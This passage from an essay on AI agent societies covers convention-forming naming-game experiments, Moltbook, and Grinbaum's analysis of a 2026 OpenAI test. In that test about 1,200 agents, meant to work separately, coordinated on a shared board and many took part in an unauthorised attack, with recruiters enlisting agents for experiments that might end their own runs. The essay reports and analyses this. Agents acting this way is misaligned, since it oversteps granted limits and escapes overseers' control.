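The agents' responses explain how this can happen without a leader. In a simpler version with two letters, agents almost always kept their letter if they had matched their first partner and switched if they hadn't. If slightly more agents happen to use M than Q, those using M will match more often and keep it, while those using Q will more often fail and switch, which makes further switches to M more likely.

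Some letters won far more often than others, although chance should have decided the winner. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the population always settled on A because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. More surprisingly, when the only choices were Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 had no clear preference in their first two encounters but developed one by the third. They chose M 50.8% of the time in the first encounter and 56.3% of the time in the third.

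The bias came from how the model responded to particular histories. An agent that had failed twice, switching letters after the first failure, returned to M in 84.8% of cases if it had started with M, but returned to Q in only 45.1% if it had started with Q. Testing an agent with no history could not reveal this difference, but the population constantly produced such histories and so amplified the difference. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test groups of models for bias, not just single models.

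The researchers also tested how firmly a population holds on to its convention. Once all the agents were using one letter, they added some that always used the other. Above a certain number, these committed agents brought everyone else over to their letter. Below it, the two letters coexisted. The threshold depended on the model and on which letter the population had started with. For Llama 3 it could be as low as 2%, which is a single agent in a population of 48, and for Llama 2 as high as 67%. In similar experiments with people, about 25% was enough. Some populations of Llama 3.1 gave up the less favoured letter even without any committed agents.

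The shared letter partly meets the usual definition of a convention, since each agent acts as though its partner will use that letter, and does so because past partners did. But people can also know that a convention belongs to their group, as Tomasello's account of human cooperation requires, and these agents had no information that a group existed. The model was also asked in the prompt which letter "Player 1" should pick, so it was formally advising a player. Neither point matters much to a Luhmannian, because the software attributed the move to the agent and the next agent responded to it.

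### Whether the models already knew how the game would end

The sociologists Barrie and Törnberg (2025) suggest a more mundane explanation in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. Language models were probably trained on the research on such games, so they may be reproducing its results instead of forming a convention of their own. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one option.

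In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that this knowledge would not be enough. All the letters are equally good, so the agents could not have learned from a textbook which one to choose. When the researchers asked models how many others they were playing against, the models always answered one. An agent that believed this and stuck to the first letter that worked would make group agreement harder, because different pairs would stick to different letters. And if the models were just reproducing the outcome described in textbooks, a committed minority could not have changed the result once everyone had agreed.

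The reply is convincing about which letter wins and about the reversals, but less so about the habit of repeating what worked, which a model could well have learned from people. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention that economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games, presumably because they have studied them. The students are still coordinating. Prior knowledge makes it less remarkable that the agents reached a convention, but the convention still exists, and one agent in 48 could sometimes overturn it.

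### Millions of agents with little to say to each other

Agents also meet outside experiments. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that over 2.8 million agents had registered. They can post, comment and vote in thousands of topical communities, and the site invites humans only to observe.

*Form Without Function* (2026) found little social life behind these features. Agents rarely returned each other's attention and hardly ever argued. Votes carried little information about quality, communities did not keep to their topics, and an agent's claimed identity rarely predicted what it did.

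People also had more influence on the site than its slogan suggests. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the loop, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people bypassed the checks meant to keep them out and ran large spam campaigns. Even genuine agents follow files in which their owners specify the agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules. If an owner instructs an agent to defend vegetarianism every morning, the resulting posts are not evidence of what agents do by themselves.

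It is hard to say how much of the activity people directed, because owners differ in how much they prescribe, and a post does not show whether the owner or the model chose its opinion. Changes in the agents' instructions give some indication. According to *Form Without Function*, strict new rules changed behaviour overnight, including how much agents posted, commented and voted, while gentle advice had little effect. The agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, which suggests they came from the models. Together, the instructions and the models leave little for the agents' dealings with one another to explain.

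Moltbook is therefore weak evidence for a society of agents, although it is by far the largest of these cases. The agents in the naming game had a reason to attend to one another because their points depended on their partners' choices, but a Moltbook agent could usually do what its file required even if no one replied.

### Conventions, roles and promises on a message board

In 2026, about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board during a test in which OpenAI had intended them to work separately. Many of them took part in an unauthorised attack. In *The Hermon Moment*, the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum (2026) examines what happened among the agents, relying on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

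The agents first developed conventions for identifying themselves, addressing messages, claiming shared resources, and pausing or blocking each other's work with words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. An agent that saw others using one of these words would adopt it, which made the word more reliable for the next agent.

Some agents also acted as coordinators, recruiters or project owners. One of them, PHASEONE10841, passed the work it had collected to another, PHASEONE[big], which assigned many tasks and encouraged others to delegate too. When a coordinator disappeared, its projects and assignments could continue under a successor. PHASEONE[big] was not the main coordinator of the attack, though visitors to the board might have taken it for the leader.

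Finally, agents made commitments and held one another to them. Recruiters looked for agents willing to take part in experiments that might end their own runs but would produce information useful to the rest. The agent KAM1196A promised to take part, writing "We should obey collective" in its reasoning. When it then asked for a delay, another agent told it to "please honor commit", and KAM1196A's reasoning ended with "We'll honor".

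Grinbaum uses these examples to argue that the order the agents had created in turn influenced them. He calls this self-transcendence, a term the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy used before him. For example, a queue consists only of people standing in line, but a newcomer goes to the end because there is a queue, which makes it longer. Similarly, an agent that found conventions and assignments already on the board treated them as reasons for what to do next, so its original task alone would not explain its behaviour. Grinbaum calls the collective "the Board", with a capital letter, to distinguish it from the software that stored the messages.

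He acknowledges that the evidence for this has limits. A model's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour. The investigators had far too many messages to read, so they used AI systems to select some, and nobody knows how typical the published exchanges are.

Another doubt is whether KAM1196A treated its promise as a reason or would have given in to any firm request. Language models comply with much of what they read, and Claudius often did what its latest customer wanted. An experiment could test this by telling an agent to honour a commitment it had never made. If it complied just as readily, the promise would not explain the compliance. Grinbaum reports that some agents obeyed such demands and others did not. Agents that weigh reasons would be expected to differ in this way, but agents reading different texts might also differ without weighing reasons.

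### Why the Board is not a company

Grinbaum places the Board above a statistical total but below a corporate agent. For List and Pettit, a group is an agent only if it forms judgements and acts on them in an organised way. The Board had no fixed membership, no clear boundary and no single procedure for reaching decisions. The three workers who had to choose between a pay rise and safety equipment could look up their company's decision, but on the Board one coordinator might assign a task while another agent vetoed it, and no rule determined which of them spoke for the Board.

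He also denies that the Board is a responsible person. In his view, responsibility belongs to practices in which people judge what someone has done and settle conflicts over it, so a system does not automatically acquire it by becoming complex or autonomous enough. No institution could hold the Board to account. An instruction from the Board is not legitimate just because an agent treats it as authoritative. Consciousness plays no direct part in this argument. Grinbaum thinks AI agents lack a felt self, but even if each had one, the Board would still have no procedure for answering a charge.

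Grinbaum worries that the way people tell the story will hide this. Newspapers soon described thousands of small exchanges as the acts of a single "swarm" or "hive mind". His title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon and so become jointly liable for a sin. The records contain no such oath. He warns that if readers imagine one and blame the Board, they may pay less attention to the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents. This warning seems right whether or not his account of the Board is correct.

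### Social patterns borrowed from people

An obvious objection is that the agents were repeating their training text. People invented vetoes, owners and promises, and wrote about them at length. A language model placed among other agents may continue the text as a novelist would, with a leader, a recruit and an appeal to honour.

Grinbaum accepts that the agents inherited their vocabulary, but replies that each had seen these words only in texts about other people's dealings, whereas on the board the agents used them to organise their own. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. People who found a club usually copy the idea of a chairperson and minutes from other clubs, and the club is no less real for that. But the borrowed forms must also have some effect. If one agent writes HOLD and another therefore leaves a file alone, the convention works, wherever the word came from. On Moltbook,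 by contrast, the agents borrowed posts, votes and communities but did little with them.

The objection is stronger against a more ambitious claim, that social order could arise in a world without any conscious beings. Cases involving language models can't show this, because conscious people wrote the texts the models learned from. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs weren't trained on text, but people still built their market and made profit their goal. Their behaviour is also the hardest to call social. They needed hundreds of thousands of periods of trial and error before their behaviour settled. Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high within 300 periods, perhaps because their training texts included what businesspeople think of price wars.
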